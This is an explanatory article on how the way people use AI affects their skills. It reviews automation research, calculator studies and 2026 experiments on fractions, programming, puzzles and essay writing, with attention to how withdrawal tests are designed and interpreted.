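# How the setting of AI use affects human skill

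## What it means for AI use to change a person's skill

People who work or study with an AI model may gain skill from it, lose skill they already had, or never develop skill they would have developed without it. Psychologists and engineers studied similar effects with earlier tools, such as autopilots and pocket calculators, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

Two hypothetical students have the same twenty algebra equations for homework and use the same AI model. One pastes in each equation and copies out the answer, while the other works at each equation and asks for a hint when stuck. Both hand in twenty correct answers, so their teacher cannot tell them apart until the exam, which they sit without AI. In the exam, the student who asked for hints solves most of the equations, and the student who copied answers solves few.

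The model accurately gave both students what they asked for. Its *model values*, the dispositions a model gets from training, such as helpfulness, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, were the same in both cases. The difference came from the *deployment context*, everything around a model that shapes its use: interface, defaults, instructions, time limits, pay, grades, staffing and who decides. Here the students chose for themselves how to use the model, under a marking scheme that rewarded only correct answers. A school could change the result without retraining the model by making hints the default or by giving no marks for homework.

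The line between the model's values and the deployment context is a little blurred. A developer could train a model to give students hints instead of full solutions, and that habit would then belong to the model's values. Several parties also share control of the deployment context. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) ask developers to build deliberate pauses and clearer displays into their software. They ask deployers (the organisations that put the software to use) to train staff, rotate them and keep up their skill in the subject itself.

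The student who copied the answers missed out on *skill formation*, which is acquiring a new skill, but lost no skill they already had. *Deskilling* is the loss of an existing skill, as when an accountant who could once reconcile a ledger by hand can no longer do it after ten years of using software.

### Why assisted scores cannot show a change in skill

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task with the AI available, and *unassisted performance* is how well the same person does a comparable task without it. An assisted score mixes the work of the person with the work of the model. Suppose that a model solves 95% of the equations in a course. A student who copies every answer will score about 95 in September and about 95 in June, whether they have learned all of the algebra in between or none of it, so the score carries no information about the student at all. Most people do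 some of the work themselves, and for them a rising assisted score is ambiguous. They may have learned something, or the model may have improved, or they may be doing more *cognitive offloading*, which is handing part of a mental task to a tool so as to spend less effort on it. (Offloading is ordinary and often sensible. A shopping list is an example.)

Scores during practice are a poor guide to learning, even when no one uses AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of decades of experiments, defines learning as relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Either can change without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group was rewarded with food from the start, one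 was never rewarded, and one was rewarded only from day 11. Until then, the third group made about as many errors as the group that was never rewarded. Once food appeared, it improved almost at once to the level of the group rewarded from the start, because the rats had already been learning the maze even though their performance hadn't shown it.

Practising one thing repeatedly in a block usually raises scores during the session, but spreading practice out usually produces better retention later. Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that people often learn the most under the conditions where they make the most errors. Learners tend not to notice this because they take fluent practice as a sign of learning, and they may come to prefer the worse method. If the same applies to AI, people's own sense of how much they are learning with a chatbot is weak evidence.

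The remedy is to test people without the AI and compare their scores. The table gives invented average scores, out of 100, for two groups of students. The AI group studies with a model for a term, and the control group studies without one. Both groups take one test with AI and one without, at the start and end of the term.

| | With AI, before | With AI, after | Without AI, before | Without AI, after |
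|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 70 | 85 | 50 | 54 |
| Control group | 70 | 76 | 50 | 60 |

A school that looked only at the tests with AI would see a gain of 15 points and a lead of 9 over the control group. On the tests without AI, the same students finish 6 points behind the control group. Both results can be true because the AI group may have become very good at using the model to score well while learning less algebra.

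This reading depends on the control group. The AI group's average score without AI rose from 50 to 54, which would look like a modest success on its own. The control group gained 6 points more, and that difference is the skill the AI group did not develop. In deskilling, experienced workers would score below their own starting level. A control group would still help there, because scores could also fall if the later test was harder.

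A *withdrawal test* measures how well people perform without AI after a period of using it, compared with people who did not have it. A *retention test* is a withdrawal test given days, weeks or months later. The delay is useful because a test straight after practice can reflect temporary states such as tiredness. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1969 experiment in which people practised climbing a ladder. Those who had little rest did worse during training but had caught up by a later test.

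Studies of this kind usually report effect sizes with confidence intervals. An *effect size* (here Cohen's *d*) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation of the scores in the table above is 15 points, the AI group's 6-point shortfall is a *d* of −0.4, which means the average control student scored higher than roughly two thirds of the AI group.

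A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. With 100 students in each group, the interval around −0.4 runs from about −0.7 to −0.1. With 25 in each group, it widens to about −1.0 to 0.2, which includes zero, so chance alone could explain the shortfall.

### Doing, judging and choosing

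A withdrawal test measures whether a person can do the task without AI. Someone who works with AI also needs to judge the model's output and know when to use the model. A person can be good at one of these skills and bad at another.

People can sometimes judge an answer that they could not have produced. A student who cannot solve an equation, for example, can still check a proposed answer by substituting the number and seeing whether the two sides match. Few tasks are this easy to check. To check a diagnosis or a legal argument, a person needs much of the knowledge required to produce one. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues treat solid knowledge of the field as a precondition for stepping in when an automated system goes wrong. But Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that people can defer to a bad recommendation in the moment without having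 lost any of their knowledge. Following an AI's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*.

A test of judgement therefore has to include wrong outputs. The examiner gives people a mix of model answers, some correct and some with errors, and counts the errors they miss and the correct answers they reject. Both counts are necessary because a person who rejected every answer would catch all the errors but also discard all the correct answers.

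Measuring whether people know when to use the tool requires another test, in which they face a mix of tasks, some that the model does better and some that they do better, and choose whether to use it for each one. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call relying on a machine too much "misuse" and neglecting one that would have helped "disuse". A withdrawal test cannot detect either, because people taking it cannot choose to use the model.

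Tsipursky advises measuring separately how well people perform with AI, how well they perform without it, and how well they spot errors, arguing that a single average productivity figure hides the differences between these. Tsipursky believes most commercial evaluations measure little beyond performance with AI.

### The irony of automation

The best-known argument that automation erodes skill, made in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates current AI by four decades. *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about process plants, where operators keep temperatures, flows and pressures at their targets. Engineers automate these plants because they consider the operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

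She argues that manual skills deteriorate without use, above all the fine sense of how hard to push a control and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching the process may have become a novice again. If the output starts to swing after they take over, they will struggle to tell whether the plant has a fault or they misjudged their own last move. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill then than on an average day.

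In this account, knowledge depends on practice, just as manual skill does. People recall what they use often, and operators build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and observing the results. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The veterans risk deskilling, and their successors may never form the skills at all, a problem that could go unnoticed while the veterans are still working.

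She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, giving them practice on a simulator. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training.

The paper is a five-page argument, and Bainbridge did not track operators over time to measure how much skill they lost. Its premises about practice and memory are well supported, but how far they apply to a given tool depends on how much people still practice the skill when using it.

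### Calculators in the classroom

Calculators are the usual counterexample to the idea that tools erode skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses as evidence that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled the results of 79 classroom studies, and Ellington (2003) pooled those of 54.

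The *EEF Maths Evidence Review* (2018), a survey of meta-analyses for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, finds that calculator use does not in general hinder arithmetic. It reports a positive effect on calculation skills when calculators are part of both the teaching and the testing, though a test that allows calculators measures assisted performance. Pupils can also become better at working *without* a calculator, but the review ties that gain to lessons that integrate calculators with the teaching of mental and other methods. Pupils in such lessons also tend to use calculators less and to better purpose, which shows skill in judging when one is useful.

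The effect of using calculators also depends on age. Hembree and Dessart found an exception in fourth grade (age about nine or ten), where average pupils who used calculators did slightly worse at computation than those who did not. In its review, the Education Endowment Foundation advises against daily use in primary school and favours freer access in secondary school. A likely reason is that young children are still learning the skill. The foundation also reports that quick recall of number facts matters for later success in mathematics, so pupils who fall behind at nine may also do worse in mathematics later.

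These findings are compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because her operators stopped practising once the machine took over, while the pupils kept doing arithmetic under teachers who decided when they could use calculators. The calculator evidence includes far more measurement than hers, and it gives good reason to doubt that tools generally erode skill. It is a weaker guide to the effects of AI, because a pupil with a calculator still has to read the problem and work out which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can take on the whole problem. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over composing the thought itself. They present this as a hypothesis with limited early support and regard the question as open.

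### When losing a skill is a harm

People can lose a skill, or never form it, without being harmed. Hardly anyone can now extract a square root by hand, and it is hard to find anyone who is worse off for it. Plato objected that writing would weaken memory, but, as Margondai and colleagues note, few people think that literacy has diminished the human mind. Lacking a skill is harmful if the tool that replaces it can fail, if somebody has to check the tool's output, or if people value the skill for itself.

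How much a failure matters depends on what can be done about it, as Bainbridge illustrates with industrial plants. If operators can shut a process down simply and cheaply, an automatic shut-down is enough and nobody needs the skill to rescue it. If a failure runs its course in a few seconds, people are too slow to respond, so only a reliable automatic response will help. Skill matters when stopping is impossible or expensive but there is still time to act, as with her example of an aircraft in the air. By the same reasoning, an AI outage lasting an afternoon matters less to a writer, who can often wait, than to a doctor who is in the middle of a procedure and can't.

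Checking a tool's output is a stronger reason to maintain skills than preparing for a breakdown, because the need for it is constant. Bainbridge observed that someone monitoring an automated system has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. She also argued that if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, approving its decisions is an impossible task for a human. Maintaining people's skills therefore protects against a tool's errors only where those people can tell good output from bad.

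People can also value a skill for itself. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the individual. Skill assures operators that they could cope if they had to, and it gives them status among their colleagues and outside work. Workers whose job has shrunk to watching a screen may insist on high pay as the last remaining mark of that status. A plant's output figures would not show this kind of loss, so whether anyone takes it into account depends largely on who decides how the plant runs.

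## Experiments that take the AI away: mathematics, reading, code and puzzles

In 2026 several research groups ran withdrawal tests in which they randomly assigned volunteers to practise with or without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally skilled at the start, so a gap at the end that is too large to be chance must come from how they practised. In a study that only compares people who use AI with people who don't, the gap may come from differences that were there all along.

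### Fractions and reading passages

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three of these experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each session took about 15 minutes. In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems that progressed from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to ones like (3/4 − 1/2) × (1/3 + 1/6). The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the last three problems served as the test. The control group did all 15 alone. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could press a button to skip a problem.

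This setting made copying very easy. The researchers had given the assistant every problem and its solution in advance, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. They also told participants that their flat fee ($2.60 in the first experiment) did not depend on correct answers. Participants could therefore copy to finish sooner for the same pay, and they had no financial reason to learn.

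On the three test problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%, an effect size of −0.45. Part of that gap probably comes from the exclusion rule. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out anyone who could not do basic fractions, so they dropped people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. In the AI group, someone who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept a larger share of its weakest members than the control group did.

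The second experiment fixed this. Everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to exclude 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that it had already seen, so that both groups lost an aid before the test. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the control group 77%, an effect size of −0.20 with a confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.03. This is the better estimate for fractions. At that effect size, the average person in the control group scored higher than about 58% of the AI group, where 50% would mean no difference.

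The third experiment used pairs of short passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. For each pair, people chose how one passage's author would respond to the other. The AI group did five pairs with AI and the control group did five without it, then both did three more without AI. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%, but with only 168 people the confidence interval is wide (−0.73 to −0.11), and the true effect could easily be as small as the one for fractions.

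| | People analysed | Solved without AI, AI group | Solved without AI, control group | Effect size | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

Even in the second experiment, the groups differed in more than access to the AI. The instructions encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the assistant. Someone with a page of working in front of them may do better on the next three problems for that reason alone. One of the three test problems had also appeared during practice, when most of the control group worked through it and many people in the AI group only saw its answer. Missing that practice is still a harm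 of copying, but a narrower one than a general drop in ability.

### Giving up

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people try less hard after using AI. They measured *persistence*, the willingness to keep working at something difficult, by how often people skipped a test problem. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so someone who skipped had chosen not to try.

The AI group skipped more often in all three experiments, but this evidence is weaker than that on solving. The difference was clearest in the first experiment, which had the faulty exclusion rule, and in the small reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer within five seconds as a skip. In the second and largest experiment, the skip rate was 10% in the AI group and 7% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

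Skipped problems account for only part of the AI group's lower scores. Of the fraction problems that people attempted, the AI group got about 71% right in the first experiment and the control group got about 83%. In the second experiment, the figures were about 79% and 83%.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up sooner. Someone who has just seen AI solve a dozen problems in seconds may come to feel that a two-minute problem is slow and tiresome. And someone who never works alone doesn't find out what they can manage, so they have less reason to expect that effort will lead to success. The experiments did not test either idea directly. Another possible explanation is that people were annoyed to lose a tool that had been giving them answers. The control group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it contained nothing new, so losing it can't have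 annoyed them much. A retention test, given after any annoyance had passed, would help to test this explanation.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of the 308 people, 61% said they mainly asked for answers, 27% said they asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they did not use it. The chat records are broadly consistent with the last answer, since 84% of the people who gave it had sent no messages.

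| | People | Solved in the test | Skipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves whether to ask the assistant for answers or hints, so these groups may have differed from the start despite the random assignment. The comparison therefore can't establish that asking for answers harms people and asking for hints doesn't. The non-users scored 12 points above the control group, although neither group had any help from AI, so the assistant is very unlikely to have caused the gap. More likely, people who were good at fractions or enjoyed them chose not to use the assistant. Similarly, people who found fractions hard or dull may have been the ones who asked for answers, and they might have scored below average anyway.

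Liu and colleagues reply that the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. This offers only a little reassurance, because one-step sums that most people get right cannot separate a fairly good solver from a very good one. The easy starting problems also make it hard to interpret the finding that people who asked for answers did 11 points worse in the test than at the start. The test problems were mostly harder, and weaker solvers would drop further on harder problems whether or not they had used AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons may not be causal. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get hints or answers. A trial in high-school mathematics came closer to doing that.

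### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Liu and colleagues tested fractions, a skill most adults already have in some form from school. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied a skill that was new to all its participants. They were 52 software developers who used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code). Trio helps a program do several jobs at once, for example by starting a second download while it waits for the first to finish.

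The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then code that fetched a set of records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, that could see their code and write a full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Shen and Tamkin told both groups to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150. But the developers knew a quiz was coming, according to a summary of the study by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works.

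The quiz, taken without AI, had 14 questions on the ideas behind Trio, on what a piece of code does, and on finding bugs. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With 26 people in each group, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI group learned less, but it gives only a rough estimate of the difference.

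The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes on average compared with about 25 for the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people in the control group ran out of time. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, because the control group kept getting stuck on points of Python unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints on those points for the main study. AI might save more time in workplaces where staff get no such hints.

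The control group also ran into more errors, with a median of three per developer compared with one in the AI group. The groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by fixing its own errors, which fits Soderstrom and Bjork's conclusion that people often learn most when they make the most errors. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

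In all research of this kind, people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of that group did so on the first recruitment platform, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools. Cheating by some of their control group would make the experiment understate the harm from AI if it happened during practice, and overstate it if it happened during the test.

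### Six patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
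| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Asked the AI again and again to check or fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69% and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. This split shows that some people with a full-service assistant did as well on the quiz as people without one. It is much less useful as a guide to how to work with AI, because the best score comes from only two people and the developers chose their own approach, as in the fraction experiment. The four who kept asking the AI to fix their code were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring, as one would expect if they were already struggling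 when they turned to it for help. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores.

The instructions probably also affected how people behaved. One developer wrote afterwards that the AI had made them "lazy" about reading the introduction to Trio. Another said the time limit had pushed them to get code rather than understand it, which was not how they normally worked. If a manager allowed an afternoon for the same work, more people might end up in the top half of the table.

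### Is it the AI or the missing effort?

Developers who use AI a lot usually also think less about the task, so it is hard to tell which weakens learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate the two with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues that together determined the order of six objects. The 124 people in the final sample solved puzzles alone for about 8 minutes, then with or without AI for 20 minutes, then alone again.

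Unlike a chatbot, the AI revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object per request. The researchers simulated it and made it always right. They randomly assigned people to have no AI, an AI that deducted 0.1 points per request, or one that deducted 0.18, and they paid a small bonus for each puzzle solved. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 (40%) never did. In the second fraction experiment, where help was free and right answers earned nothing, only 12% reported doing without it. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if deductions and bonuses affect whether people ask for help.

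Almost everyone got better at the puzzles. The researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, this rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for people with expensive AI and 1.32 for people with cheap AI. This order is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but the difference between no AI and cheap AI is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a threshold that chance alone would meet about one time in ten. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI.

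To compare use with effort, Wu and colleagues estimated each person's ability before and after from their accuracy and speed, and then fitted this model:

change in ability = *a* + *b* × starting ability + *c* × solo share + individual variation

*Solo share* is the fraction of time on a puzzle that a person works before first asking for help. Two people can each ask for help ten times and have very different solo shares, if one asks at once and the other thinks for two minutes first. The estimate of *c* was 0.125, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian equivalent of a confidence interval) from 0.002 to 0.246. This means that people whose solo share was one standard deviation above average gained 0.125 more than people with an average solo share, on a scale where the average gain was 0.668. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly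 zero. They conclude that the gain depends on how much independent thinking people keep up, rather than how often they use AI.

The conclusion is sensible, but the data support it only weakly. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero, and it includes zero once the model also accounts for which group people were in. The interval for requests runs from −0.122 to 0.124, so it does not rule out a harm from frequent requests nearly as big as the estimated benefit of solo work. The 75 of 124 people who never asked for help have a solo share of 100% by definition, so solo share partly reflects whether a person used AI at all, which is one of the two things Wu and colleagues wanted to tell apart. They also point out that people chose their own solo share, so even a solid link would not show that effort caused the gains.

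### When an agent writes the code

In all the experiments so far, people had to ask for each piece of help and usually had to copy it over themselves. A *coding agent* takes an instruction and edits the files directly. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to have a worse effect than their chat assistant because agents require even less of the user.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code, with buttons to accept or reject each change. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, so the experiment compares two ways of offering the same AI. It had no group without AI.

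The students with the agent built better web pages in less time. They then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code. Some questions tested whether they recognised parts of the code, and others tested whether they knew what a part was for or what would happen if it changed. The agent group scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Even the students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time, and so had the best chance to read them, scored below the chatbot group's average.

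Balepur and colleagues stress that knowing one's own code is different from having learned to program, since a skilled programmer can fail to recognise code they never read. For a more practical test, they gave everyone 20 minutes to add features to their page, including a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, if anything. But it had started from pages that worked better, and it came out behind when the researchers adjusted for that. The adjusted result deserves less weight than the unadjusted one because it compares students whom the random assignment had not matched. Without the adjustment, the agent group could extend its code about as well, despite understanding it far less well.

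These differences did not show in the web pages. Students with the agent built equally good pages whether they had done well or badly on an initial web programming quiz, but among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on the quiz built better pages.

The students in the agent group rated their understanding of their code lower but still preferred the agent. In the Trio study, the control group also reported learning more than the AI group. People may therefore judge the effect of AI on their learning better than older research on practice would suggest, at least when the difference is large, but they won't necessarily act on that judgment.

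### Missed practice and lost skill

Because these experiments assigned people at random, they can support a claim about cause and effect. When help is free and complete, and nothing rewards learning, people who practise with AI tend to do worse when it is taken away a few minutes later. The Trio study and the second fraction experiment are the best evidence for this.

None of the experiments shows that the effect lasts, because all of them tested people within the same session. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether it would last for hours or days. The only hint that it might comes from a study of chess training. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, players who could use AI help whenever they liked learned less, and the difference was still there weeks after training ended.

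The stakes were also low. Shen and Tamkin note that their developers had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it. Someone who expects to maintain a program or sit an exam might use the same assistant more carefully. But they might also be under more pressure to deliver quickly, in which case the experiments would understate the problem.

The experiments fit skill formation better than deskilling, although Liu and colleagues present their results as part of the research on deskilling. The developers had never used Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. The puzzle solvers improved in every group, but they improved less when help was easy to get. The fraction experiments come closest to deskilling because the participants had learned fractions years before, but ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. More likely, the control group got a short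 refresher and the AI group missed it. To show deskilling, researchers would have to run withdrawal tests over months with people who are already good at a task.

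## Experiments on writing

Essays, emails and cover letters are harder to score than fraction problems because they have no single right answer. They also serve two purposes. A manager who asks an employee for a two-page proposal wants a good document, but usually also wants the employee to think the plan through and be able to defend it in a meeting. If AI drafts the proposal, the document may be better but the employee less prepared.

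Researchers have used four main outcomes to study this:

- The quality of a later unaided text. This is a withdrawal test of writing skill, scored by raters who do not know who practised with AI.
- Recall of one's own text, for example whether people can quote a sentence from an essay they have just finished. Poor recall suggests that they paid little attention to the text, though good writers forget their own sentences too.
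- Sense of authorship, or how far people feel that the text is theirs.
- Similarity between writers. This describes a group, and it can rise even while every individual text improves.

### The ChatGPT essay study

In the best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one had no tools. Each person completed three sessions in their assigned group, wearing electrodes that recorded their brain activity. In a fourth session, which only 18 people completed, those from the ChatGPT group wrote without it and those from the group without tools wrote with it. The sessions were spread over four months.

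The clearest result is that 83% of the ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written in the first session, according to Margondai and colleagues. The other two groups did much better, with no detectable difference between them. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that over the four months these users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", and called the effect "cognitive debt".

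In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) question how much the recall result means. AI-written sentences may be more complex and so harder to quote, and quoting a sentence tests memory for wording more than understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked people about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers. People who reported a low sense of ownership may simply have been right, because they had written less of their essays.

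People can also be wrong about which ideas were theirs. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people generated and developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they had become significantly worse at telling their own ideas from the AI's. The decline was largest where the person and the AI had both contributed.

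The fourth session is the most relevant to skill because it was the only one in which people who had been writing with ChatGPT had to write without it. But it was not a proper withdrawal test, since everyone who had practised without tools now had ChatGPT, and so no group both practised and wrote unaided. The topics were also familiar from earlier sessions, which may have helped people or changed how they worked. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding groups that keep the same tool on a familiar topic.

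If the 18 people split evenly, only nine switched in each direction. With groups that small, a confidence interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so only a very large effect would be detectable. The paper's results and discussion sections also contradict each other about this session. According to the results section, people who had stopped using ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, but the discussion section has the result the other way round.

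### What the brain recordings can show

The electrodes measured electrical activity at the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Kosmyna and colleagues looked at *connectivity*, how closely the signal at one electrode tracks the signal at another. They reported that it was strongest in people without tools, weaker in people using a search engine and weakest in people using ChatGPT.

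Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant if it was significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections therefore did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall, as Stanković and colleagues point out. The groups also do not always rank in the order the summary suggests. In some frequency bands the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group, and in the beta band it had more significant connections than the group that used no tools.

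The number of comparisons is another problem. Kosmyna and colleagues allowed for up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If the groups did not differ, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They applied a correction for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but did not report how strict it was or make clear which tests it covered. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more common and less demanding standard of 80% would require roughly 100 people.

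The recordings are hard to interpret mainly because reading and editing a chatbot's essay is a different activity from composing one, so brain activity should differ between the two. Larger samples would not fix this. Leg muscles would likewise be less active in someone taking a lift than in someone climbing the stairs, but that would not show that the first person's legs had weakened. The finding closest to a lasting effect is that former ChatGPT users had reduced connectivity in the fourth session, but it comes from the same few people and lacks the same comparison.

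Like Stanković and colleagues, Kohrs and colleagues published a comment criticizing the study, in which they document problems with its analysis and reporting. Margondai and colleagues cite that comment and treat the study as "suggestive at most". The study provides reasonable evidence that people remember little of an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote for them, but almost no evidence about whether they become worse writers.

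### Practising cover letters with an AI tool

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested writing skill directly in *Coach not crutch* and found that AI improved it. They ran three experiments with more than 7,200 adults recruited through Prolific and preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses.

In the first experiment, 2,238 people spent two minutes editing a badly written cover letter. They then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find. The researchers randomly assigned them to rewrite another letter with an AI tool, rewrite it without the tool, or skip the practice. The tool instantly rewrote the letter to follow the five principles, and people could then edit the result. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI. They had an incentive to do well, and the researchers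 disabled copying and pasting.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each letter on how well it followed the five principles. Human judges also read pairs of letters, without knowing how the writers had practised, and chose the applicant they would rather interview.

| Comparison | Difference in score (effect size) | Pairings won with human judges | Difference in score a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool vs practising alone | 0.38 | 54% vs 50% | 0.41 |
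| AI tool vs no practice | 0.47 | 54% vs 47% | 0.46 |
| AI tool vs feedback from human editors | 0.20 | 51% vs 51% | not reported |
| AI tool vs Google Search | 0.46 | 51% vs 47% | not reported |
| AI tool vs practising alone (repeat) | 0.34 | 51% vs 47% | 0.29 |
| Seeing an AI example vs practising alone | 0.37 | 52% vs 47% | 0.32 |

In the first comparison, the average person who practised with the tool scored higher than about 65% of those who practised alone. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the effect is roughly 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. The advantage was just as large in a retention test a day later. Lira and colleagues say that 87% of people returned for that test, but a chart caption gives 1,294 people, which is 58% of the original sample. Either way, the benefit lasted longer than the few minutes covered by the experiments on fractions and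 code.

People who used the tool also put in less effort. They practised for an average of 3.7 minutes, compared with 4.2 for the others, and made about a quarter as many keystrokes. Of 150 outsiders who saw the design, 65% had ranked practising alone as better for learning than practising with the tool. People who had used the tool reported learning about as much as the others. Soderstrom and Bjork's warning about self-judged learning therefore applies here too, though in this case people failed to notice a gain.

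The scoring probably overstates the tool's benefit. The tool applies the same five principles that GPT-4o used to mark the test, so anyone who imitated its output would score well. Using an AI as the marker is a smaller concern, because GPT-4o's scores matched those of two human raters about as closely as the raters' scores matched each other, and a second AI model gave similar results. But the human judges, who could prefer a letter for any reason, saw a smaller benefit. In the comparison with professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience, the tool's advantage disappeared when the human judges decided.

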